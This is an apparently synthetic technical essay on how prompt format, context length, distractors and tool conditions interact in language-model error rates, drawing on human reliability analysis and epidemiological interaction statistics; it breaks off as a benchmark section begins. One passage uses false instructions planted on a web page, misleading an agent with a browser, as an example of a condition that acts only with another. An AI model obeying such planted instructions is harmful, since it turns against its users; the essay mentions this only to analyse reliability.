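# Interaction effects among prompt format, context and tool conditions in language model error rates

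## Error-rate multipliers and what it means for conditions to interact

A large language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, when the model can call outside tools, carry out tasks such as cancelling an order. A model's error rate is the share of tasks it fails. This rate varies with the wording and layout of the prompt, the amount of text the model has to read (its context), irrelevant or misleading material in that text, and the tools available. Each of these is a condition, a feature of how someone uses the model that can vary while the task stays the same. Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

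Interaction matters to risk analysts because they would like to handle conditions one at a time. They would measure the error rate in a standard setting, find the factor by which each adverse condition raises it, and multiply the standard rate by the factors for the conditions present in a deployment. This procedure comes from human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear control rooms.

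### The template from human reliability analysis

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use SPAR-H to estimate the probability of an operator's error. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), the analyst first decides whether the job involves diagnosis (any thinking, from reading instruments to deciding to act), action (such as turning a dial) or, in most cases, both. Each part has a nominal error probability, which for action is 0.001. The analyst then rates eight "performance shaping factors": available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor stays at its nominal level and changes nothing if it does not drive performance or if the analyst knows too little about it. Every other factor contributes a multiplier, which is above one if the factor makes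 errors more likely and below one if it makes them less likely. The final probability is the nominal value times all the multipliers.

Suppose, for illustration, that high stress doubles the chance of error, complexity doubles it again, and poor procedures multiply it by five. Together they multiply it by 20, so an action that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts would go wrong once in 50.

Plain multiplication has no ceiling. With multipliers of 5, 5 and 50 the product is 1,250, and the "probability" comes out at 1.25. For such cases Whaley and colleagues give an adjusted formula, in which N is the nominal probability and C the product of the multipliers:

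p = N·C / (N(C − 1) + 1)

In the example it gives 0.56. The formula looks like a patch, but it has a simple meaning, which two lines of algebra bring out:

1 − p = (1 − N) / (N(C − 1) + 1)

p / (1 − p) = C · N / (1 − N)

The odds of failure, p / (1 − p), are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The adjusted formula therefore multiplies the odds by C, while the ordinary rule multiplies the probability by C. The two rules give similar results when errors are rare (0.0196 and 0.02 in the first example) but very different results when errors are common. An analyst who switches to the adjusted formula only when the product exceeds one would report a lower error probability for worse conditions, with 0.999 at C = 999 and 0.50 at C = 1,001.

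The multipliers have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. SPAR-H's main source documents do not explain clearly where the values came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) aims to fill that gap. The factors also overlap. Whaley and colleagues note that stress often results from short time, high complexity or poor procedures, and they warn against counting one influence twice. If a task takes long because it is complex, the analyst should decide whether time or complexity is the main driver and penalise only that one, unless each has a separate harmful effect. Even without double counting, multiplication assumes that stress raises the error rate by the same proportion whether procedures are good or bad.

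### The same arithmetic for AI systems

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose applying reliability engineering, including human reliability analysis, to AI. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious. They study human operators who work alongside AI systems, and point out that the values in existing methods were not set with such systems in mind. If analysts keep using static methods, they write, these would ideally include new task types and context factors made for the purpose. Their objection is stronger when the failure is in the AI system itself.

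The Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors*, an online resource, already applies such multipliers. It starts from an accidental failure rate of about 9% for a general language model, then multiplies it by 0.5 to 4 for task complexity and by 0.5 to 5 for domain sensitivity. Its worked example is a code-review agent of moderate complexity, for which both multipliers are 1 and the estimate stays at 9%. A very complex task in a safety-critical domain would come to 0.09 × 4 × 5 = 1.8, which is not a probability, whereas the odds rule would give 0.66. The page describes most of its figures as extrapolations, so it is evidence only that such multipliers are in use, but the calculation still shows a problem with multiplying a high starting rate. SPAR-H seldom meets this problem in routine use, because a multiplier of 20 raises a nominal rate of one in a thousand only to 0.02.

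### Conditions and errors in language models

For language models, the factors corresponding to stress and procedures fall into four groups. Prompt format covers how the user puts the request, such as whether a multiple-choice question labels its options with letters or numbers. Context length is the amount of text the model receives. The same question about a contract might come with the one relevant page or with all 200. Distractors are passages that the answer does not need and that may compete with the passage it does need, such as last year's price list next to the current one. Tool configuration covers which tools the model has, how their interfaces look and whether they work properly. For example, a database tool might return its fields in a different order, or time out.

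Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested counterparts of some of these conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They evaluated 15 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through tools. They reran tasks with reworded instructions (their illustration is "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription"), changed environments (reordered fields, other date formats, renamed parameters) and deliberate tool faults.

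What counts as an error depends on the task. In question answering, it is usually an answer that doesn't match the reference; in coding, a program that fails at least one test; and in agent tasks, commonly a wrong end state, such as a refund that never reached the customer's account. Mishra and colleagues define failure broadly, as any deviation from expected performance, and add that its specific meaning depends on the domain. The definition can itself create an effect. If an automatic grader cannot read an answer because of its layout, a change of prompt format will raise the error rate even where the model's reasoning was sound. A pass-or-fail score also gives a harmless formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file, a weakness that Rabanser and colleagues stress.

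Not every published ratio is an error multiplier. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under a changed condition by baseline accuracy and cap the result at 1. The same ratio can correspond to different error multipliers. At a ratio of 0.9, a baseline accuracy of 90% falls to 81%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%, a multiplier of 1.9. A baseline accuracy of 50% falls to 45%, so the error rate rises from 50% to 55%, a multiplier of 1.1. The cap also hides any improvement over the baseline. Each ratio covers only one kind of change, so the ratios do not show what happens when a reworded request and a faulty tool occur together. Rabanser and colleagues average the three ratios into a robustness score, which was not meant to predict the error rate under combined conditions.

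### The separability claim

A configuration is one particular combination of model, prompt, context, tools and harness, the harness being the software that runs an agent's loop and passes its tool calls back and forth. Analysts pick one configuration as the reference, and the error rate there is the baseline error rate. The claim behind the borrowed practice is then:

error rate = baseline × k(format) × k(length) × k(distractors) × k(tools)

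Each k is the multiplier for the level of that condition and equals 1 at the reference level. The formula requires each k to keep the same value in every combination of conditions. For example, if distractors multiply the error rate by 3, they must do so in short and long contexts, with letters and with numbers, and with a working search tool or no search tool. Conditions that meet this requirement are called separable.

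In the weaker form of the claim, someone can multiply together the multipliers measured for one model, but has to measure them again for the next. In the stronger form, the multipliers carry over between models, so a new model needs only a new baseline. The tables of human reliability analysis resemble the stronger form, since an analyst looks up a value for high stress without testing the particular operator on shift.

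Both claims reduce the number of measurements needed. Four conditions with two levels each make 16 configurations, or 160 across ten models. Under the weaker claim, a baseline and four multipliers per model describe all of them, for a total of 50 numbers. Under the stronger claim, ten baselines and four shared multipliers are enough, for a total of 14. The stronger claim would save the most work, which matters because developers replace their models every few months and an analyst who has to re-estimate everything for each release may never catch up. It also fails more easily, because a model can satisfy the weaker claim perfectly while having multipliers unlike those of any other model.

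### Reading interaction from a two-by-two table

The smallest test of separability needs four error rates. The ones below are invented.

| | No distractors | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt format | 5% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar prompt format | 10% | 40% |

Alone, the unfamiliar format doubles the error rate and the distractors triple it. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the standard ways of comparing the fourth cell with the other three. The first uses differences. Distractors add 10 percentage points under the familiar format and 30 under the unfamiliar one, so the difference of differences is 20 points. If p11 stands for the error rate with both conditions present, p10 and p01 for the rates with only one, and p00 for the baseline, this quantity is

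p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

A positive value means the combination is super-additive, doing more harm than the sum of its conditions' separate effects, and a negative value means it is sub-additive.

The second comparison uses ratios. Distractors multiply the error rate by 3 under the familiar format and by 4 under the unfamiliar one, and the ratio of ratios is 4/3, or about 1.33. In symbols it is

(p11 · p00) / (p10 · p01)

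The separability formula requires this quantity to equal 1. If the fourth cell had been 30%, the multipliers 2 and 3 would have predicted it exactly, but the difference of differences would still have been 10 points. The word "interaction" therefore means little without a stated scale, and the mix of easy and hard tasks behind the averages also matters.

Epidemiologists, who developed much of this vocabulary, often distinguish interaction from effect modification. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) reserves "interaction" for the joint effect of two factors and uses "effect modification" when one factor's effect differs between groups, such as carriers and non-carriers of a gene. By that usage, format and distractors interact, while a distractor effect that differs between two models is effect modification. The arithmetic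 is the same, with models replacing formats as the rows of the table, so studies of language models can use "interaction" for both.

"The effect" of distractors can mean a simple effect or the main effect. A simple effect is the effect at one fixed setting of everything else, here 10 points in the first row and 30 in the second. The main effect is the average over the settings of the other conditions, here 20 points, though neither row shows a 20-point effect. The average also depends on how the settings are weighted. If nine requests in ten use the familiar format, it falls to 12 points. A study that changes one condition at a time from a fixed baseline measures one simple effect per condition. It leaves the bottom right cell empty, so it does not measure the main effect or the interaction.

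The error rate in each cell is also uncertain. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Rabanser and colleagues measure this run-to-run variation by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)² from the share p of successful runs. The result is 1 for a task the model always passes or always fails and 0 for one it passes half the time. Two models with an error rate of 50% can therefore score 1 and 0, if one fails the same half of the tasks every time and the other fails each task half the time. Interactions are noisier than single error rates because a difference of differences combines the noise from four cells. With 50 independent runs per cell, the 20-point interaction in the table would have a standard error of about 10 points.

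An analyst who had measured only the single changes in this example would predict a 30% error rate for the combination, but the true rate is 40%. The gap can widen quickly with more conditions. If the baseline error rate is 0.1% and each of four conditions doubles it, multiplying the effects predicts 1.6% when all four are present. But if each of the six pairs also has a ratio of ratios of 4/3, with no further interaction, the true rate is about 9%. Interactions in the other direction would make the prediction too high, and an operator might then restrict a system that was safe enough.

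These mistakes do the most damage when conditions are combined, as they largely are in ordinary use. Four two-level conditions allow 16 configurations, and testing one change at a time covers only the baseline and the four configurations that differ from it by one change. The other 11 combine two or more changes. An agent several hours into a job, for example, has a long context, much of it stale, and tools whose output nobody tidied up for a benchmark. The mistakes can also lead to a poor choice of remedy. VanderWeele and Knol argue that when resources are limited, differences in risk show where an intervention will help the most people, and the same reasoning holds here. Removing distractors would prevent 10 failures per 100 tasks under the familiar format and 30 under the unfamiliar one, but an analyst using a single multiplier of 3 would expect it to prevent only 20 under the unfamiliar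 format.

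## How scale and task mix create or hide interactions

To tell whether two conditions interact, analysts first need to decide what error rate they would expect from the combination if there were no interaction. At least three rules for this are in common use, and they give different answers. The error rates in this table are invented, and the question mark stands for the combination.

| | No distractors | Distractors |
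|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt format | 10% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar prompt format | 20% | ? |

In an example where the error rate is 10% at baseline, 20% with the format change alone and 30% with the distractors alone, the predicted rate with both depends on how the effects combine. If they add percentage points, it is 40%. If they multiply the error rate, by 2 and by 3, it is 60%. If they multiply the odds of failure, by 2.25 and 3.86, it is 49%. Each rule is addition on its own scale (probability, log error rate or log odds), because multiplying a quantity adds to its logarithm. A measured rate of 45% would be super-additive on the probability scale but sub-additive on the other two.

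VanderWeele and Knol point out that two conditions that both have an effect cannot follow the adding rule and the multiplying rule at once. The proof takes one line. If the effects add, then

p10·p01 − p00·p11 = (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00)

If the effects of two conditions add on both the probability scale and the log scale, one of the conditions has no effect. The same is true for the log and log-odds scales. When both conditions have an effect, those effects can add on both the probability and log-odds scales, but only if the four error rates are balanced around 50%, as 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% are. Reporting an interaction "on some scale" therefore shows little more than that both conditions matter.

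Additive and multiplicative predictions can differ widely, as in a lung cancer study discussed in *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007). Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7 and asbestos alone by 10.2. Adding the effects predicts a joint factor of 31, multiplying them predicts 221, and the observed factor was 43. The departure from the additive prediction was not statistically significant, while multiplying would have overstated the joint risk fivefold.

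### Interactions that a change of scale removes

In the example that introduced interaction, the error rates were 5% at baseline, 10% with an unfamiliar format, 15% with distractors and 40% with both, which is more than adding or multiplying the separate effects predicts. Multiplying the odds predicts only 27%, so the conditions interact on that scale too. But the interaction disappears if the four rates are replaced with the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, which keep the rates in order and change only the gaps between them. The format then adds one point with or without distractors, and the distractors add two points under either format.

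Statisticians call such an interaction removable. Loftus (1978) explained in *On interpretation of interactions* that every interaction in a two-by-two design is removable unless it crosses over, meaning that one factor's effect changes direction or disappears at some level of the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate removability with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Speed and travel time are both valid measures, but the two increases are equal in speed and unequal in time saved.

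Psychologists worry about this because they study things they cannot observe, such as memory strength, and a recall rate interests them mainly as a sign of that strength. An operator of an AI system ultimately has to predict the error rate itself, because failures cost money or do damage. Another scale can still help as an intermediate step, if it also holds for untested combinations. Berrington de González and Cox add that it would be a mistake to achieve additivity by using a scale that is very hard to interpret, and the scores 0 to 3 are an example of such a scale.

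If an effect changes sign between conditions, no increasing change of scale can remove the interaction. Suppose worked examples in the prompt cut the error rate from 30% to 20% under one format and raise it from 25% to 35% under another. Any increasing scale keeps 20% below 30% and 35% above 25%, so the examples still lower error under one format and raise it under the other, and no single number can describe both effects. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who never had, whereas among obese women the factor was 0.67. Chance can also produce an apparent reversal. VanderWeele and Knol describe a simple test for two groups, in which one accepts a reversal if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies wholly above zero in one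 group and wholly below zero in the other.

An interaction also survives rescaling if the effect is exactly zero in one setting but not in the other, because no increasing transformation can make two equal rates differ. In practice, it is hard to establish that an effect is exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions "borderline" because a test that finds no effect may have been too weak to detect one, especially when the task is so easy or so hard that the rate can barely change.

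With three or more levels per condition, an interaction can remain under every change of scale even without any crossing. Loftus takes the test for this, called double cancellation, from measurement theory. Suppose that, on some scale, three formats (p, q and r) and three context lengths (a, b and c) each add a fixed amount to the score. If r with b scores at least as high as q with c, and q with a scores at least as high as p with b, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms shows that r with a must score at least as high as p with c. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two inequalities hold (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35), but r with a scores only 0.50 against 0.55 for p with c. No rescaling can make that table additive, even though scores follow the same order in every row and the same order in every column.

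### Ceilings and floors

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a condition can multiply it by at most one divided by the baseline rate. That limit is 2 at a baseline of 50% and 100 at a baseline of 1%. A condition that more than doubles the error rate on easy tasks must therefore have a smaller multiplier on hard tasks with a baseline of 50% or higher.

Odds have no upper limit, so an odds multiplier can stay the same at every baseline, as in SPAR-H's adjusted formula. The multiplier on the error rate then shrinks as the baseline rises. For a condition that triples the odds, it is 2.94 at a baseline of 1%, 2.5 at 10%, 1.5 at 50% and 1.07 at 90%. Someone comparing a strong model with a weak one might see the smaller multiplier and conclude that the weak model is more robust, even though the condition has the same effect on the odds for both.

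In other cases the risk ratio is stable and the odds ratio varies, so the odds are not always the right choice. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6, both in patients with a mild baseline risk (1.5%) and in those with a moderate one (20%). The odds ratio differed slightly between the groups, at 0.60 and 0.55, while the absolute benefit differed far more, at 0.6 and 8 percentage points. Whether the risk ratio is stable also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The chance of avoiding a stroke rose by a factor of 1.01 in the mild-risk group and 1.10 in the moderate-risk group.

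Benchmarks also limit the error rates that can be measured. A model that guesses among four options fails 75% of the time, so a condition that makes the question unreadable cannot push the error rate much higher. The odds scale does not correct for this because its ceiling is 100%. Low error rates are distorted by mistakes in the reference answers. If 5% of those answers are wrong, true error rates of 1% and 3% are measured as about 6% and 8%, and the multiplier falls from 3 to about 1.3.

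### Averaging over easy and hard tasks

A scale that removes all interaction on every task can still leave some in the average error rate. Suppose a model fails easy tasks 1% of the time and hard tasks 50% of the time, and each of two conditions triples the odds of failure on every task, whether or not the other is present. On easy tasks the odds go from 1/99 to 3/99 with one condition and 9/99 with both; on hard tasks they go from 1 to 3 and then 9. The table gives the resulting error rates averaged over two task mixes, and compares the rate under both conditions with the three predictions an analyst could make from the baseline and the single-condition rate.

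| Tasks | Baseline | One condition | Both | Adding points | Multiplying odds | Multiplying error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| Hard | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 112.5% |
| Half easy, half hard | 25.5% | 39.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 5.9% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

In the equal mix, one condition multiplies the error rate by 1.53. Applying that multiplier twice predicts 59.6%, ten points above the true 49.2%. Multiplying the odds instead gives the exact rate for each kind of task, but not for the average. In the averages, adding the first condition multiplies the odds by 1.87 and adding the second multiplies them by only 1.51, which looks like an interaction even though the conditions don't interact on any task.

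The mix also changes the single multiplier, which rises from 1.53 in the equal mix to 1.72 when 90% of the tasks are easy. The error multiplier for a mix is the average of its tasks' multipliers, weighted by each kind of task's share of the baseline failures. Here the multipliers are 2.94 for easy tasks and 1.5 for hard ones. Easy tasks produce only 2% of the failures in the equal mix, so the overall multiplier is close to 1.5, but they produce 15% when 90% of the tasks are easy. A multiplier published for one benchmark therefore depends partly on that benchmark's mix of tasks. The mix can also change the direction of an interaction. On the probability scale, the combination is sub-additive in the equal mix and super-additive in the mostly easy one.

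Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, provide such weights for the risk difference and the risk ratio, and show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. In the example, the odds ratio is 3 in both subgroups but 1.87 overall, which no weighted average of 3 and 3 can produce. This discrepancy arises because odds are a nonlinear function of probability, not because of a flaw in the experiment, which uses the same tasks with and without the condition.

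How much this matters depends on the tasks. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility alone produces a large gap only when the effect is strong and the risks differ greatly between subgroups. If the two kinds of task failed 20% and 40% of the time, tripling the odds of failure on each would multiply the odds calculated from their average failure rate by 2.82. The gap is larger for benchmarks that mix trivial and nearly impossible tasks. Pooling results from several benchmarks does not remove the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a similar mistake in medicine, where standard meta-analyses assume that every trial gives an unbiased estimate of the same subgroup-level effect.

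An analyst who knows the error rates for easy and hard tasks can avoid this problem by tripling the odds on each and then averaging the resulting error rates, which gives exactly 49.2%. Colnet and colleagues distinguish this method, which reweights the outcomes predicted for each subgroup and works for any effect measure, from averaging the subgroup effects themselves, which works only for collapsible measures. Both methods require knowing how the new mix of tasks differs from the old, and tasks labelled "hard" may still differ widely from one another.

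### Three ways in which conditions could really interact

Scale and averaging can produce interactions even when the conditions work independently. Other interactions come from how the conditions cause failures. Two conditions could draw on the same limited resource, one could substitute for the other, or one could be needed before the other has any effect. The next table gives invented error rates for these three cases, then for two comparison cases in which the conditions work independently.

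| How the conditions cause failures | Baseline | A only | B only | Both | Multiplying error rates predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 5% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Substitution | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| A needed before B can act | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Independent: separate causes | 5% | 15% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Independent: two stages | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

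Suppose two conditions draw on the same spare capacity, and each uses up one unit of it. Out of 100 tasks, the model has no spare capacity on 5 and fails them even with neither condition. It has less than one unit to spare on another 5, and between one and two units on 30. The model then fails 10 tasks under one condition and 40 under both, which is super-additive. If the tasks leave less slack, with 30 below one unit and 5 between one and two, the error rates are 5% with neither condition, 35% with one and 40% with both, which is strongly sub-additive. If conditions share a resource, we should therefore expect small separate effects, then a steep rise, then saturation.

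The loads add up, so there is no interaction on a scale of capacity used. If spare capacity followed a logistic distribution across tasks, the log-odds rule would also fit the average error rates perfectly. The same table can therefore support two claims that are both true, that the conditions compete for a resource and that they do not interact on the log-odds scale.

Two harmful conditions substitute for each other when either is enough to cause failure on the same tasks, as with a missing page and an unreadable scan of that page. The joint error rate then stays near the larger of the separate ones. Helpful conditions can also substitute for each other. If a search tool halves an error rate of 40%, and pasting the relevant document into the prompt also halves it, using both may still leave 20%, because they supply the same fact. Multiplying the two effects would predict 10%. When helpful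 conditions substitute, the difference of differences is positive because more failures remain than adding the separate reductions would predict.

*One condition may be needed before another can act.* False instructions on a web page cannot mislead an agent that has no browser. Adding a browser but showing it only clean pages does not raise the error rate, and neither does planting the instructions where the agent cannot reach them. Each change alone multiplies the error rate by 1, so multiplying the two effects predicts no increase, but the combination fails 30% of the time. VanderWeele and Knol cite a similar case in genetics, where certain variants seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. Since the effect is zero in one setting and positive in the other, the interaction holds on every scale. It is also the worst case for testing one change at a time, because neither test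 would detect any harm.

None of these patterns reverses the sign of an effect. A reversal requires a condition that has both a benefit and a drawback. For instance, extra examples in the prompt may reduce errors while the model has spare capacity and increase them once it has none.

When causes of failure are independent, the ratio of success rates can stay constant while the ratio of error rates changes. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens when an intervention gives some patients a new and sufficient cause of harm, unrelated to their other risks. Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette, where one round multiplies the player's chance of survival by 5/6, whatever the other risks. Similarly, a tool that crashes fatally in one run out of six would multiply an agent's success rate by 5/6, raising an error rate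 of 10% to 25% but one of 50% only to 58%. When failures are rare, the error rates from separate causes nearly add. For interventions that prevent harm, Huitfeldt and colleagues reach the familiar conclusion that the ratio of failure probabilities can stay constant. Applying an error-rate multiplier from one setting to another assumes the same for harmful conditions, although a constant failure ratio fits prevention better than it fits a new cause of failure.

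That mechanism is failure in stages. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent steps, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the probability of the first step and another multiplies the probability of the second by five, so both together raise the risk of disease exactly tenfold. An AI system has the same structure if an error gets through only when the model makes a mistake and a checking tool misses it. If a harder task raised the mistake rate from 10% to 20% and a damaged checker raised the miss rate from 10% to 50%, the system would have the error rates in the table's last row.

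Inferring a mechanism from a table is much less reliable. VanderWeele and Knol show that if p11 exceeds p10 + p01, some individuals must have the outcome under both exposures together but under neither alone. If each task's outcome is fixed in each configuration, rates of 10%, 15% and 40% would mean that at least 15% of tasks fail under both conditions together but under neither alone. But the two-stage disease passes the same test, although neither exposure changes the other's effect. A multiplicative fit can likewise come from separate causes that reinforce each other.

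### How far a well-chosen scale helps

A defender of separable multipliers can argue that most of these difficulties come from the choice of scale, and that the interactions would be small on a better one. In support, *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports the argument that a common odds ratio within subgroups can hold across populations with widely different baseline risks, while a common risk ratio cannot. Reversals also seem uncommon. Berrington de González and Cox call them relatively rare in their field, and when Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal, only four clearly could not be removed by rescaling. Both findings come from research on patients and experimental subjects, so they are at best a starting guess for language models.

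Choosing a scale by testing for interaction is difficult because the test can have more power on one scale than on another. *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, a Cochrane abstract, reports simulations in which the standard test for varying effects showed such a difference in power, and either scale could have the advantage. An interaction that is significant for differences but not for odds ratios is therefore weak evidence that the odds are the better scale.

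Choosing the scale after seeing the data is also risky, because in a single two-by-two table where both conditions always do harm, some scale will make their effects add exactly, as the scores 0 to 3 did. The defence is informative only if the analyst fixes the scale first and it then predicts combinations that weren't used to choose it. The test also has to use tasks of similar difficulty, or predict for each kind of task separately before averaging. Otherwise a correct scale can fail the test, as the log odds did by five points in the equal mix.

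## Studies that change one condition at a time on several models and versions

Most of what researchers know about individual conditions comes from studies that keep a set of tasks fixed, change one condition, such as the layout of the prompt, and compare the error rates before and after. Researchers then repeat the comparison on other models, which gives one simple effect for each model.

These studies produce a table of results with one row per model. They can test the stronger form of the separability claim, that multipliers carry over between models. They cannot test the weaker form, about combining one model's own multipliers, because they never run a task under two adverse conditions at once. When the rows are successive versions of one model, the table shows how long a measured multiplier stays valid.

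### Prompt format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that measures how much prompt layout alone affects accuracy. A small grammar generates layouts that mean the same to a human reader. It varies the capitalization of field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each name, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, but never the words. Testing every layout on every example would take too much compute, so FormatSpread tests layouts on small batches and runs more tests on those that look best. It then repeats the search for the worst. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts it finds.

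Researchers tested several Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 classification tasks, using ten random prompt layouts for each task. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 layouts, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. In one extreme example, removing the colon after the field names raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

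Which layouts worked well also varied by model. When one layout did worse than another on Llama-2-7B, it also did worse on Llama-2-13B in 57% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 56% between Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% between Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version. Many pairs of layouts probably differ by less than the sampling error, which pulls these figures towards 50%, but sampling error cannot explain all of the disagreement. When Sclar and colleagues compared Llama-2-13B with Llama-2-70B, changing the layout reversed one model's lead of at least two points in 14% of cases, and in 76% of those reversals both leads were statistically significant.

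The effect of one formatting choice may depend on the others. If two successive changes, such as a new separator and then new capitalization, each changed accuracy by a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the layout, both would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. Sclar and colleagues found this in 32% to 34% of such sequences, close to the one in three expected if the accuracies before, between and after the changes were unrelated. Sampling noise alone would also give one in three, so this result only hints at interaction among formatting choices.

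*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tests coarser format differences on four versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Each model received the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML (the last three are common ways of marking up structured text). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, going from JSON to Markdown raised GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate from 40.3% to 50.0% (a multiplier of 1.24), but lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 22.2% to 18.7% (0.84) and that of a newer one from 26.1% to 18.8% (0.72). On a programming test, JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5-turbo and by far the worst for the older GPT-4 version, which failed 78% of the problems with JSON and 24% with plain text.

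To see whether related models share format preferences, He and colleagues listed the formats that were statistically as good as the best one for each model. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of formats on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was above 0.7 for the two GPT-3.5 versions but often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agreement between the GPT-3.5 versions is weaker evidence of shared preferences than it looks, because comparing them is close to comparing a model with itself. They differ mainly in how much text they accept, and their MMLU scores with JSON were 59.7% and 59.4%.

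Some of the sensitivity comes from grading. When Sclar and colleagues compared the start of the output with the expected answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points. That share fell to 11% when they instead took the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports a larger difference between grading methods. The rank correlation between the standings of four open models across 12 prompt templates rose from 0.31 under rigid matching rules to 0.92 when another language model judged the answers. The extra failures are real for an operator whose software reads answers by rigid rules, so the right figure depends on how the output is used.

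By 2025 the average effect of layout was much smaller in the strongest models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reducing sensitivity to layout on 52 tasks and eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. Ten of the tasks were also run on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which the researchers classed as frontier models. The mean gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If each range is centred on the model's typical accuracy, the worst layout produces about 1.1 times as many errors as the best for GPT-4.1, 1.2 times for DeepSeek V3 and 1.6 times for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some individual tasks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still had gaps of 8 to 10 points.

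The remedies worked unevenly. Batch Calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers, significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight open models. Majority voting over several layouts cut the spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Seleznyov and colleagues also varied how the model gives its answer, so this part of their study tests two conditions together. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was 16 points when the model wrote out its answer and 1.5 points when the researchers picked the most probable option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 5.5 and 3. Layout and answering method therefore interacted far more strongly in Gemma than in Llama.

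Requiring structured output can reduce accuracy more than changing punctuation does. On hard mathematics problems in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), requiring answers in JSON lowered accuracy by 36.2 points for Haiku, 28.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 12.2 for GPT-4o. Requiring XML lowered it by 30.0, 28.0 and 13.2 points, so the paper attributes the loss to the general burden of complying with a format. The loss also depends on how JSON is requested. GPT-4o-mini failed 40% of the problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 49% with the provider's light JSON mode (a difference within chance) and 66% with a long schema in the prompt. The two JSON conditions therefore multiplied its error rate by about 1.2 and 1.65. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 outputs from four models, also found that models differ sharply in their sensitivity to output instructions.

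*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (ICML 2026) covers 50 open models. It links lower prompt sensitivity to supervised fine-tuning, larger scale, dense architectures (which use all their parameters for every word) and examples in the prompt. Its "interactions" are joint effects of several parts of the input, such as words, on the model's output score, not interactions between experimental conditions. The results therefore do not help predict the error rate when an unusual format and a distractor occur together.

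### Five presentation factors on five models

Format studies cover one kind of condition, while *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) compares five using the benchmark CogLoadBench, released in November 2026. The benchmark changes how each problem is presented but keeps its question and answer the same. This approach comes from the psychology of learning, which separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty that its presentation adds.

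The tasks fall into three families. In contextual reasoning, the model follows a five-step chain in which invented substances turn into one another, and names the first substance. In mathematics, it solves a short word problem. In analogy, it infers the rule that changes two-letter codes and applies it to a new code.

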